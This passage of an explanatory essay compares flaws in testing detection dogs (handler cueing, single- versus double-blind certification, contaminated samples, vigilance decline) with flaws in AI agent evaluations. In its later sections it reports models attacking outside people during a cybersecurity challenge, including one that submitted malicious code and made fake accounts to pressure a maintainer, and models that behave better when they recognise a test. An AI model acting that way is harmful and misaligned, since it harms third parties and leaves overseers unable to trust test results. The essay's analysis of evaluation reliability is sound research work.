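The rarity of targets doesn't explain why an agent would complete fewer ordinary tasks in use than in a test. If it completes 80 percent of a fair sample of a firm's tasks, we should expect it to complete about 80 percent of the others. The agent can succeed or fail at every task, so there is no equivalent of the many searches with no target, where a dog can only give false alerts. Rarity also can't explain why maintainers in METR's study accepted so much less of the agents' code than the automatic grader did, because both judged the same work.

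The same arithmetic applies when a supervisor relies on an agent's own report that it has finished. An agent might report success on 95 percent of the tasks it completes and on half of those it fails. If it completes 60 percent of easy tasks, 74 percent of its reports of success on them are true, but if it completes only 20 percent of harder tasks, that share falls to 32 percent. A supervisor who had learned to trust these reports on the easy tasks would be misled by about two in three of them on the harder ones.

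## How handlers and testers give away the answer

The detection rate and false alert rate used in Bayes' rule usually come from a test. If someone at the test knows where the targets are and gives away their location, both rates will look better than they should. Dog trainers call such a signal a cue, and the person giving it often doesn't realize it.

### How a cue works

Suppose a handler believes there are drugs in the boot of a car. As the dog reaches the boot, she slows down, looks at it or lets the lead go tight. The dog has earned rewards at moments like this before, so it sniffs for longer, glances up at her and perhaps sits. She reads this as an alert and thinks the dog has confirmed her suspicion.

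*Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) lists other cues that Papet noticed while testing dog teams, such as tapping a surface, circling back to a place the dog has already sniffed, or reaching too soon for the reward. In an Iowa case the paper discusses, the handler walked backwards in front of the dog, tapping the car and saying "Drugs!" The prosecution's expert saw this as an ordinary way to direct a dog's attention. The court reasoned that the handler couldn't have cued the dog to the right spot without knowing that the drugs were there. Ensminger and Papet call that logic incorrect. A handler who only suspects that drugs are in a certain spot can still cue the dog to it, and the suspicion may turn out to be right.

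The best-known case of cueing is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was responding to tiny movements that his trainer and others made without knowing it. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, add that the onlookers interpreted what they saw according to their expectations.

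A dog handler's expectations can likewise cause errors by changing what the dog does, or by changing only what the handler thinks it did. The word "alert" is vague enough to allow the second kind of error. Agencies have used it for anything from a change in the dog's behaviour to its final trained response, according to guidance that NIST hosts.

### Eight searches with nothing to find

Lit and colleagues took 18 certified teams to a church, chosen because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three targets, and that a piece of red paper marked a target in two of the rooms, according to UC Davis (2011), but none of the rooms contained a target. One room had only the red paper, one had hidden sausages and tennis balls as decoys to interest the dogs, one had the paper at the same place as the decoys, and one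 had neither paper nor decoys. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time, while an observer who didn't know the set-up wrote down where the handler reported alerts.

The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. Ensminger and Papet note that handlers reported at least one alert in 85 percent of the searches, or about 122 out of 144. One team apparently made no alerts, so the other 17 must have alerted in about 90 percent of their searches.

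The red paper affected the location of the alerts much more than their number. The average number of alerts was similar in all four rooms, although the rooms without paper had more searches with no alert. In the marked rooms, alerts clustered at the paper and were more common there than at the sausages and tennis balls, which suggests that the handlers' beliefs mattered more than the dogs' own interest in the food and toys.

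The study is good evidence that a belief can steer alerts to a particular place, but it is less clear how much of the 85 percent was due to belief. The researchers led every handler to expect targets in every room and had no comparison group of handlers who knew the rooms were empty, so we can't tell how many false alerts the same teams would have given without that expectation.

One of several objections Ensminger and Papet raise is that the rooms may have smelled of marijuana and gunpowder. At the start of each testing day, an experimenter carried bags of both into the rooms and briefly put them down by the door, to keep up the pretence that there would be targets. Lit and colleagues reply that no dog alerted near the doors where the bags had been. Lingering odour also wouldn't explain why alerts clustered around the red paper, though it might explain some of the other alerts.

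Another objection is that the study relied on the handlers' own reports. Nobody filmed the searches, so there is no way to check whether the dogs gave their trained response. This makes little difference to a driver, since officers search the car on the handler's word either way. But a trainer needs to know whether to work on the handler's movements or on how the handler reads the dog. Lit herself called for the study to be repeated with cameras.

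The deception also gave handlers an unusually strong reason to expect drugs. Ensminger and Papet compare it to telling a handler that a suspect has just left a pound of marijuana in a car. In most traffic stops the handler has a much weaker reason, so the 85 percent figure doesn't estimate how often dogs alert falsely on the road. But handlers often have some reason. Police in Bloomington, for example, called for Lex only when they already suspected drugs.

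A later study reportedly disagreed with Lit and colleagues. According to the blog post *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), the study found that false alerts rose when handlers held false beliefs, but not by a statistically significant amount. That is weak evidence against an effect, because a small study can easily miss a real one.

### When handlers know how many targets there are

*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) tested dogs and handlers in conditions closer to ordinary work. The study used 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs search for scented oils in competitions. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target each, and the third contained none. The researchers told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. They didn't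 tell the others how many targets there were.

In the empty area, the sport handlers who didn't know the number searched for 69 seconds longer than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. The professional teams showed no significant difference in either respect. Knowing the number made no significant difference to false alerts in either kind of team.

This doesn't show that handlers' beliefs have no effect on false alerts. Eight of the 20 professional teams gave a false alert in the empty area, and even a split of six in one group of ten and two in the other would not have been statistically significant.

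The information may also not have changed what the handlers believed. Handlers in the two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked afterwards how strongly they had expected a target in the third area. One reason may be that half of the professional teams missed the target in the first area and 35 percent missed the one in the second. A handler who knew there were two targets but had found only one had good reason to expect the other in the third area.

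The two studies also told handlers different things. Lit and colleagues gave them a false location, while DeChant and colleagues gave them the true number of targets, so both sets of results could be right. Handlers can also call a false alert without holding a false belief. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and knew that the last area was empty, yet two of them still called an alert there.

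DeChant and colleagues filmed the dogs, and the videos show how much the results depend on how the handler reads the dog. When professional teams missed a target, the dogs had sniffed at it for an average of 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby. The dogs had apparently noticed something, but the handlers didn't call an alert. A handler who paid more attention to long sniffs might find more targets, though one who already expected drugs might also call more false alerts.

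### Keeping the answer from the assessor

Most certification tests are single-blind, so the assessor knows where the targets are. Lazarowski and colleagues point out that the assessor can cue both the dog and the handler. An assessor might stop writing or stand too still when the dog reaches the right suitcase. If the handler notices, even unconsciously, and slows down, the dog gets the cue from the handler.

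Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test using 133 drug-dog teams that took annual certification trials between 2012 and 2017. In the double-blind trials, the number of targets was also a secret. Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, a summary of the study, gives these pass rates:

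| Search | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94% | 72% |
| Luggage | 100% | 88% |

Behaviorist Book Club concludes that handlers had been reading the assessors' cues. That may explain much of the drop, but the researchers don't conclude this in their abstract. The double-blind trials may also have been harder because they were unfamiliar, or because a handler who doesn't know the number of targets has to decide when to stop looking.

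Many teams that failed a double-blind trial passed at the second attempt. The researchers take this as a sign that a little practice helps, and it probably does, but some of those teams would have passed a retest without learning anything in between.

Fred Helfers, a retired detective and one of the study's co-authors, has run double-blind certification exercises for about 15 years, according to HITS's *Conducting Double Blind Exercises for K9 Team Certifications and the ORT process* (2026), which advertises his class for handlers. LAist describes one of his tests, in which he rolls a die to decide which rooms or cars the dog will search. Sometimes the dog searches several in a row with nothing hidden in them. KUNR (2017) reports that Helfers said some new teams had failed such a run because the handlers couldn't stop expecting drugs and "overworked" the car. This is only his impression,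 but it resembles what Lit and colleagues found, even though nobody had lied to these handlers.

DeChant and colleagues also compared single-blind with double-blind searches and found no significant difference in accuracy, but the judge knew where the target was in both. In the "double-blind" searches, she faced a wall. She was also a researcher who knew about unintentional cueing, and other assessors may not. The result suggests that a careful assessor can avoid giving much away, although Pfungst had trouble suppressing his own signals to Clever Hans even after he had discovered them.

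Lazarowski and colleagues consider double-blind tests the only kind that truly reflects real work, where nobody knows the answer. Certifying bodies have been less insistent. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the SWGDOG guidelines call for at least two of three types of assessment, only one of which is double-blind. A team can therefore meet this requirement without taking a double-blind test. The guidelines also note that a double-blind test may not be able to cover every skill.

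The main argument against working double-blind is that nobody present can tell the dog or the handler whether they are right. Weiman (2026), in *The Double Blind Training Trap*, calls double-blind training "shared ignorance", because a trainer has to reward or correct a dog at the right moment. He doesn't object to double-blind testing. But British security guidance seems to recommend double-blind training as well, judging by the title of a paper that Surrey Police list, "Why You Should Train And Test Detection Dogs Double Blind".

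Weiman is right about timing, but the problem can be partly solved. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* describes a certification of wildlife dogs in which the evaluators didn't know where the samples were, so they inspected the spot whenever a dog alerted. The dog can then get a reward for a correct alert after a short delay. A miss is harder to deal with, because nobody knows about it until the search is over.

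Some tests are difficult to run double-blind. In *A case study comparing the detection ability of cadaver detection dogs*, the researchers wanted to use the same grave sites throughout and decided that this ruled out a double-blind design. Their main trainer knew where the grave was and watched from a distance.

Handlers also have less scientific reasons to object. KUNR reports that some don't like hearing that they may be cueing their dogs, and some don't believe it is possible. Others complain that double-blind tests are too hard and that too many teams fail. A tester writing in Pest Management Professional replies that dogs that do well in real searches usually pass. Lit, who used to be a handler, has called her study "a real career-ender", according to WSIU. But the 20 handlers whom Quigley-McBride and colleagues surveyed were generally positive about double-blind tests.

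### The same habit in a test and on the road

Cueing makes a dog team look better in a test where someone knows the answer, but it can make the team much worse at work. Suppose a team finds 90 percent of targets and alerts on 10 percent of blanks when nobody cues the dog, but in half of all searches the dog ignores what it smells and does what the handler expects.

| Situation | Detection rate | False alert rate |
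|---|---|---|
| No cueing | 90% | 10% |
| Test in which the handler knows the answer | 95% | 5% |
| Road, where the handler suspects every car | 95% | 55% |

In the test, the handler's expectations are always correct, so cueing improves both rates. On the road, the handler expects drugs in every car, including the clean ones. If 40 percent of the cars contain drugs, the hit rate falls from 86 percent without cueing to 54 percent with it.

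An alert is supposed to give officers a reason to search in addition to their existing suspicion. Ensminger and Papet observe that if a handler passes a hunch to the dog, the alert doesn't independently support the hunch. If the dog always follows the handler, the hit rate is the base rate of 40 percent, as it would be for a dog that alerted every time.

A double-blind test prevents the first problem but may not reveal the second. The handler has no reason to suspect one suitcase in a row of ten, so a habit of cueing the dog may do little harm during the test. At work, though, the handler may have watched the driver shake and change his story. To find out whether a team can resist that kind of suspicion, a certifier would have to create a false one, as Lit and colleagues did with the red paper in their study, where all the teams were certified.

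### Helpful customers in tests of AI agents

An AI agent that works through text can't see a tester's face, but the people who build a test can still give it help that a real user wouldn't. The comparison with dog handlers is an inference and doesn't appear in the studies of agents below.

Testers can help an agent by describing a task more completely than a real user would. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated customers, and a task counts as successful only if the agent leaves the shop's database in the one correct state and passes on all the required information. The customer's instructions must therefore contain enough detail to lead to a single right answer. Real customers may forget an order number or not know what they want.

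It is hard to say how much this raises scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were often sensitive to rewording, which suggests that a neatly phrased request could matter. Test descriptions can also leave out necessary information, as in the SWE-bench problem whose checks looked for a function name that the description didn't give.

There is better evidence on the simulated customers themselves. The "customer" in τ-bench is another AI model, which plays the part from written instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced it with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. They used 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times the agent succeeded, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated customer.

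The agent's average success rate was 50 percent with simulated customers and 45 percent with American participants. Among the participants, it succeeded 51 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing only with simulated customers would have given a good estimate for the first group but one that was far too high for the second.

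The errors also went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with Americans.

Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. They classed tasks as hardest when the agent failed all five attempts, and some of those failures may have been bad luck, so a sixth attempt with the simulated customer might also have gone better. The drop from 60 to 39 percent is harder to explain this way, though it comes from only three tasks.

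The simulated customers used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39 percent of their turns, compared with 20 percent for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated customers. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only some of them, while the simulated customers seem to have followed theirs more precisely.

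The choice of model to play the customer also affected the score, so a developer could raise the score without changing the agent. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67 percent with one model as the customer and 76 percent with another.

The study probably misses some of the difficulty of real customers, because its participants also worked from written instructions and none of them had actually bought the wrong shoes. But GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer agents may cope better with vague or incomplete requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes another experiment that puts people in the customer's place while keeping the τ-bench agent and grader the same.

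Test designers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. For example, a test called SWE-Together reconstructs software developers' sessions and adapts their feedback to what the new agent does, according to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026).

Developers can also give away answers by adjusting an agent's instructions and tools until it does well on a particular test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same 50 tasks, and every version would complete 60 percent of tasks in the long run. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best will score about 73 percent on average, just by luck. The developer may also read the failed attempts and add hints that fit those tasks, such as which database to check first. These hints are harmless if customers bring the same problems, but if they don't, the score partly reflects help from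 someone who has seen the answers. Testing the agent on tasks the developer hasn't used for tuning would show how much of the gain is real.

A user's suspicion might influence a deployed agent much as a handler's influences a dog. A bank employee who asks an agent to explain why a payment is fraudulent has already suggested the answer. The comparison of real and simulated shoppers doesn't test this, but a developer easily could, by showing the agent the same honest payments twice, first with a neutral question and then with a suspicious one, and counting how many more it flags with the suspicious question.

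## How a test can be learned or recognised

A dog team can score too well even if nobody at the test hints at where the explosive is. When a trainer rewards a dog for sitting at a tin of explosive, the dog has smelled the explosive, the bag around it and the ink on the label. If those smells always come together in training, the dog can earn its reward by learning any of them. It will then get the same high score on a test that uses the same materials, whichever smell it has learned.

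### Marker pens, bags and empty containers

When Karpinsky and colleagues tested working explosives teams, a Sharpie marker pen drew more false alerts than any other distractor. Anti-static bags, latex gloves and alcohol wipes also drew many. Among the blanks, an empty container of the kind that holds training samples drew the most.

Trainers handle several of these things along with explosives. They label containers with markers, store explosives in anti-static bags and wipe surfaces with alcohol before and after they put out a sample. A dog that has learned the smell of the bag will do well in any test where the explosives come in bags and nothing else does. The researchers had weighed their own explosives into anti-static bags, so such a dog could have found some of their targets by smelling the bag. It would have lost marks only because they also put out bags without explosives. It might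 miss a bomb that had never been near such a bag.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Banana peel, motor oil and taco seasoning, which have no obvious connection with storing explosives, also drew many false alerts, so some dogs may simply have reacted to strong smells. Dogs sometimes uncovered the hidden items, so seeing a familiar container may have prompted some of the alerts on empty ones. In the standard searches, distractors drew hardly more false alerts than blanks (8 percent compared with 7), though the difference was larger in the realistic scenarios (14 percent compared with 8). Comparing dogs whose trainers use marker pens with dogs whose trainers don't would give more convincing evidence.

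Dogs can also learn where targets tend to be. Lazarowski and colleagues describe dogs that favour the position where they most recently or most often earned a reward, and dogs that give false alerts at the last position in a line. If every line of four boxes holds exactly one target, a dog that has correctly passed three boxes can correctly alert at the fourth without smelling it. Including some lines with no target removes this advantage. Random placement also helps, but if several targets happen to be in a dog's favourite position, the rewards will strengthen its preference.

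### The smell of a urine test

Medical Detection Dogs, a British charity, discovered a problem of this kind while training six dogs to recognise prostate cancer from urine. Guest, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *A Lesson in Standardization*, report that the cancer samples came from patients at a hospital in Milton Keynes. The hospital could supply few samples from people without cancer, so the charity collected control samples from healthy volunteers at its own events. Everyone believed that both sets had been handled the same way.

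After up to 70 days of training, the dogs found 93.5 percent of the cancer samples and alerted on 12 percent of the controls. The charity then added 79 controls from healthy volunteers at the hospital. The average false alert rate rose to 33 percent, and one dog's reached 57 percent. The extra errors were on the new controls, and the sessions still included the old ones, so the average rate on the new controls alone must have been higher than 33 percent.

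The detection rate fell only to 88 percent, so a tester who measured nothing else would have seen little wrong. The cancer samples still came from the hospital, so they presumably still carried the smell that the dogs had learned.

To find the cause, the researchers collected seven samples from five healthy people, varying where the pots had been stored, where people gave the sample and which site's procedure the staff followed. The procedure mattered most. The odds that a dog would correctly ignore a sample were about four times as high if staff had followed the charity's procedure instead of the hospital's. The team watched both procedures and saw that hospital staff dipped a urinalysis stick into the sample, while the charity's staff poured a little urine onto the stick. Only the hospital's samples had touched a stick, and the dogs had probably learned its smell.

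The evidence that the stick was responsible is weaker than the evidence that something at the hospital was. Only two of the seven samples had gone through the charity's procedure, and they came from two people whose urine the dogs may have found easier to ignore for some other reason. There were many more hospital controls, 79, but the effect of the stick can't be separated from the effect of anything else the hospital samples had in common.

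The charity then standardised its procedure and retrained the dogs, but only three of the six learned to ignore the difference in handling. By the end, those three found 88 percent of cancers, with a false alert rate of 20 percent, up from 11 percent in the first stage. But the final controls were also harder, because they included men with other urological diseases.

*Feasibility of integrating canine olfaction with chemical and microbial profiling of urine* describes a later double-blind trial with samples from the United States, in which two of the three dogs, Florin and Midas, appear to have taken part. Each dog found five of seven cancers, with false alert rates of 24 and 30 percent. A dog that alerted at random at those rates would find five or more only 1 to 3 percent of the time, so the retrained dogs had probably learned something about the disease. But with only seven cancers, the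 true detection rate could be anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent.

### Dogs that seem to have memorised the samples

An earlier prostate cancer trial at Cambridge handled its samples more carefully, with the same research team collecting every one in the same way, but it still went wrong. In *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection*, Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues (2014) trained ten dogs to pick out the one cancer sample in a row of samples. The handler didn't know where it was, and the person who did was out of sight. Because donors were scarce, the dogs often met urine from the same person several times.

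Only two dogs learned to do this better than chance. In its last 30 runs before the first test, Dog A was right 80 percent of the time, and the researchers were convinced that it could smell prostate cancer. They then gave it double-blind tests with urine from people it had never encountered. Each row had four samples, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

| Dog | Last 30 training runs | Double-blind test on new samples |
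|---|---|---|
| Dog A, first test | 80% | 2 of 15 |
| Dog A, after eight more months of training | not given | 2 of 16 |
| Dog B | 50% | 4 of 16 |

Elliker and colleagues think the dogs had most likely memorised the smell of each donor. Dog A would have needed to remember at least 12 cancer samples to do as well as it did before the test, and earlier research had shown dogs remembering at least ten odours. The two dogs also showed no agreement when they chose among samples from the same donors, although agreement would be expected if both had learned to smell the disease. Dog B's result is weaker evidence than Dog A's, because a dog that was right half the time would score four or fewer out of 16 about 4 percent of the time.

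Memory can't explain one of Dog A's training results. The dog also chose correctly in six of eight runs with entirely new samples, which is unlikely to be luck. It may have given up a working method during its first double-blind test, because the handler had to reward every choice, right or wrong. The researchers corrected this in the second test, where a referee on the telephone said whether each choice was right, but the dog did no better.

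The Cambridge and Milton Keynes trials needed different precautions. New samples revealed the problem with the Cambridge dogs, but new cancer samples from the Milton Keynes hospital would also have smelled of the stick, so the dogs would have kept finding them. Double-blind testing wouldn't have helped there either, because the smell was in the pot. A good test needs new targets and blanks that have been handled in the same way as the targets.

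### Leaked questions and faulty graders

*Olfactory Science and Technology in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a review of cancer-sniffing research, suggests that the Cambridge dogs may have been "overfitting", a machine-learning term for learning the training examples too closely to cope with new ones. AI models can do the same with test questions, because they learn from huge amounts of public text and code, and many tests are public.

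SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from open-source projects, so both the faults and the programmers' fixes are online. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had one AI model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini recited details of one task when given little more than its reference number. The questioning model had been given the answers, but another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

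It is less clear how much this raised scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the automatic checks required a setting that was not in the problem description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. If all 31 successes came from memory, they would account for about 6 percentage points of the score on a 500-problem test. Memory may also have helped with other problems.

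Some of this knowledge is useful outside the test, since an agent that remembers the release notes of public software would help a programmer who works with that software. It would not help with a company's private code, so the score would overstate how well the agent would perform there.

The leak gave agents a bigger advantage because some of the graders were faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59 percent. About a third of the 138 had checks that allowed only one way of writing the fix, and nearly a fifth had checks for things that weren't in the description. The flawed problems make up at least 16 percent of the whole test, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 percent. An agent that hasn't seen the original fix will fail many of these problems even if its own fix is good, while one that remembers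 the original can pass.

The audit concerned graders that reject correct work, but graders that accept incorrect work are more dangerous for users. In METR's study, some of the code that passed every check didn't even fix the fault. If a developer trains an agent on problems with such checks, the agent is rewarded for passing them, much as the dogs in Milton Keynes were rewarded for finding samples that smelled of the stick. This comparison is an inference, because METR examined only the finished code, not how the models had learned to write it.

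OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. Its models reproduced much less of that test from memory, and none could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI also favours problems that experts write privately. Test designers can write as many new problems as they can pay for, which gives them an advantage over the Cambridge researchers. But each new test is useful only while its answers stay out of the training data.

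### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It goes further than anything in the dog studies, because a model that recognises a test could behave well there and differently elsewhere, whereas a dog that alerts to a marker pen will presumably do so both at a test and at an airport.

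Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in 2025 by showing nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

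Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much models improved.

The measurement can have the same fault as the cancer samples. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 percent of the variation in ratings. If most of the real conversations in a study came from one company's models and most of the test transcripts from another's, a model could score well by recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues corrected for this only lightly because some of their groups of transcripts were small.

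These scores also come from asking models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never check for one while it works. Some models do raise the possibility unprompted. According to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 20 percent of cases at the start of its training and 80 percent by the end. Models may also recognise a test without writing that down, so such counts are a minimum for how often recognition occurs.

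There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to weaken its response to being tested, and its answers moved closer to those it gave in ordinary use. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model's output so often included the claim that it was being tested.

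### Newer models that attacked less

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran into this problem after an incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

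In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on whether other models would do the same. The researchers gave eight models a cybersecurity task in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
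| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more than GPT-5.5 had. But Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of its runs.

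The better score therefore has two possible explanations. The newer models may have become less willing to attack outsiders, in which case they should also attack less at work. Or they may have become better at noticing alignment tests and behave well when they do. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test but attacks in 20 percent of its other runs. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of the simulated runs, it will attack in 1 percent of them. If it suspects one in only 5 percent of similar runs at work, it will attack in 19 percent of those. Its test score would be the same as that of a model that attacks in 1 percent of runs both in the simulation and at work.

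Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently choose between these explanations. Anthropic, which has studied similar incidents of its own, tentatively attributes a decline in the biased reasoning behind them to changes in training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations, but both explanations could be partly right. Comparing attack rates only in runs where the models voiced no suspicion would help a little, although a model might have suspicions it didn't voice.

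A test made up of direct questions would have given a much better impression of Mythos 5 than its behaviour justified. In a replay of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked it directly, the model usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

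Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed that no real person was involved. This is only partly reassuring, because such beliefs can be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated, often on poor grounds. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

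All of this evidence on attacks comes from cybersecurity challenges, so it may be a poor guide to how well an agent handles refunds or expense claims. An agent that tries equally hard everywhere would get the same score whether or not it noticed the test, but a model's effort could change too. Li and colleagues warn that a model may deliberately underperform on an ability test, which would make its score too low. If an agent instead worked less carefully whenever a user described the task in a certain way, a test with different wording would overstate how well it does that work.

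## How performance changes with rare targets, long work and unfamiliar places

A dog team can earn an accurate score on a fair test and then get worse, because the job itself changes how the dog searches. The best-documented cause of this decline is that working dogs, especially explosives dogs, hardly ever find a target.

### Why a dog stops searching

*A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues, 2023) describes a dog's task as a chain with two links. In the first link, the dog searches on the handler's command and sometimes finds the target odour. In the second, it alerts to the odour and gets food or a toy. Because the odour so often comes just before the reward, finding it becomes rewarding too, and this keeps the dog searching. Where the odour almost never turns up, searching goes unrewarded and fades, which psychologists call extinction.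 The habit of alerting should survive, because it still earns a reward whenever the dog finds the odour.

The researchers tested this with 18 shelter dogs and a machine that released odours from three ports. In each trial, a dog had 45 seconds to sniff the ports. It could hold its nose in the one that smelled of smokeless powder, a propellant, or leave all three alone if none did. Each dog worked in two nearly identical rooms, one representing the training site and the other the workplace. At first, 90 percent of trials in both rooms included the powder. The researchers then cut this to 10 percent in the workplace room and kept it at 90 percent in the training room.

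| | Training room (90% of trials with a target) | "Work" room (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 94% | 47% |
| Trials that ran out of time | 3% | 53% |
| Alerts when the dog sniffed the port with the target | 98% | 98% |

The dogs still recognised the powder almost every time they sniffed it, but they no longer checked every port. In their first session with rare targets, 17 of the 18 dogs fell below the 85 percent accuracy required in training. Most of them would still have done well on a test in the training room that same day.

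The dogs also gave about five false alerts per session in the work room, compared with one in the training room. But they had 36 blank trials in the work room and only four in the training room, so the higher count doesn't show that they had become more prone to false alerts.

All the dogs recovered in the first session after the targets came back, and four had returned to the required standard even while targets were rare. The decline is therefore neither permanent nor universal. But even when targets were rare, they appeared in one search in ten, far more often than a bomb dog can expect at work.

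Rare targets may also change how a dog responds to what it smells. *Influences of indication response requirement and target prevalence on dogs' performance* describes an experiment with four dogs. As targets became rarer, the dogs could still tell them from other samples about as well as before, but they became more inclined to respond that no target was there. This shift lowers both the false alert rate and the detection rate. It might partly explain why the COVID-19 dogs at Helsinki airport gave so few false alerts, although an experiment with four dogs is weak evidence for that.

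### The path that was always clean

*The role of context specificity in learning* (Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel, 2005) reports the same decline in seven highly trained explosives dogs. The dogs alternated between two similar paths, path A, which always had five hidden explosives, and path B, which never had any. Within a few sessions, they searched much less on path B but as well as ever on path A.

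The researchers then used only path B and hid one explosive there every fourth day. The dogs were significantly less likely to find it than in the first experiment. To test whether the rarity of targets explained this, the researchers repeated the schedule on a new path, C, which looked much like B. The dogs searched path C with more motivation and found more of the explosives. Their experience of path B had therefore reduced their performance more than the low number of targets had.

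A dog's certification result may not reflect how well it searches where it works. A dog that patrols the same terminal every day may have learned to expect no targets there, yet search a test site eagerly because it has no such history with that site.

Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues (2015), in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, came close to showing this directly. They trained 21 dogs on three explosives and one harmless odour, then split them into three groups of seven. Angle and Waggoner (2021), in *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*, give further details of the experiment, which took place in a closed elementary school. For six and a half weeks, each group searched its own part of the building once or twice every weekday. One group regularly found explosives there, another found only the harmless odour, and the third found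 nothing.

The dogs in the third group became noticeably less thorough after just three searches. Twice during those weeks, all the dogs went back to the original training site for a day of practice with all four odours. The three groups did equally well there, even a week before the final test. The researchers then hid explosives throughout the school, at first without telling the handlers. The third group found 23 percent of them, while the other two groups kept their high detection rates.

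Those dogs still remembered the smell of explosives, and an examiner at the training site would have had good reason to pass them. The 23 percent is a rough figure because it comes from seven dogs per group and one building, but the laboratory results show an effect in the same direction.

How easily a dog recovers is less clear. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues report that the third group needed six searches with planted explosives to catch up with the others. But when Gazit and colleagues put one explosive on path B in each of 12 daily sessions, their dogs never regained their normal motivation there. The dogs in the school could find up to four targets in a search, which may have helped. The two results also concern different things, since a dog might find most targets again while still searching with less enthusiasm.

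### Ways to keep a dog searching

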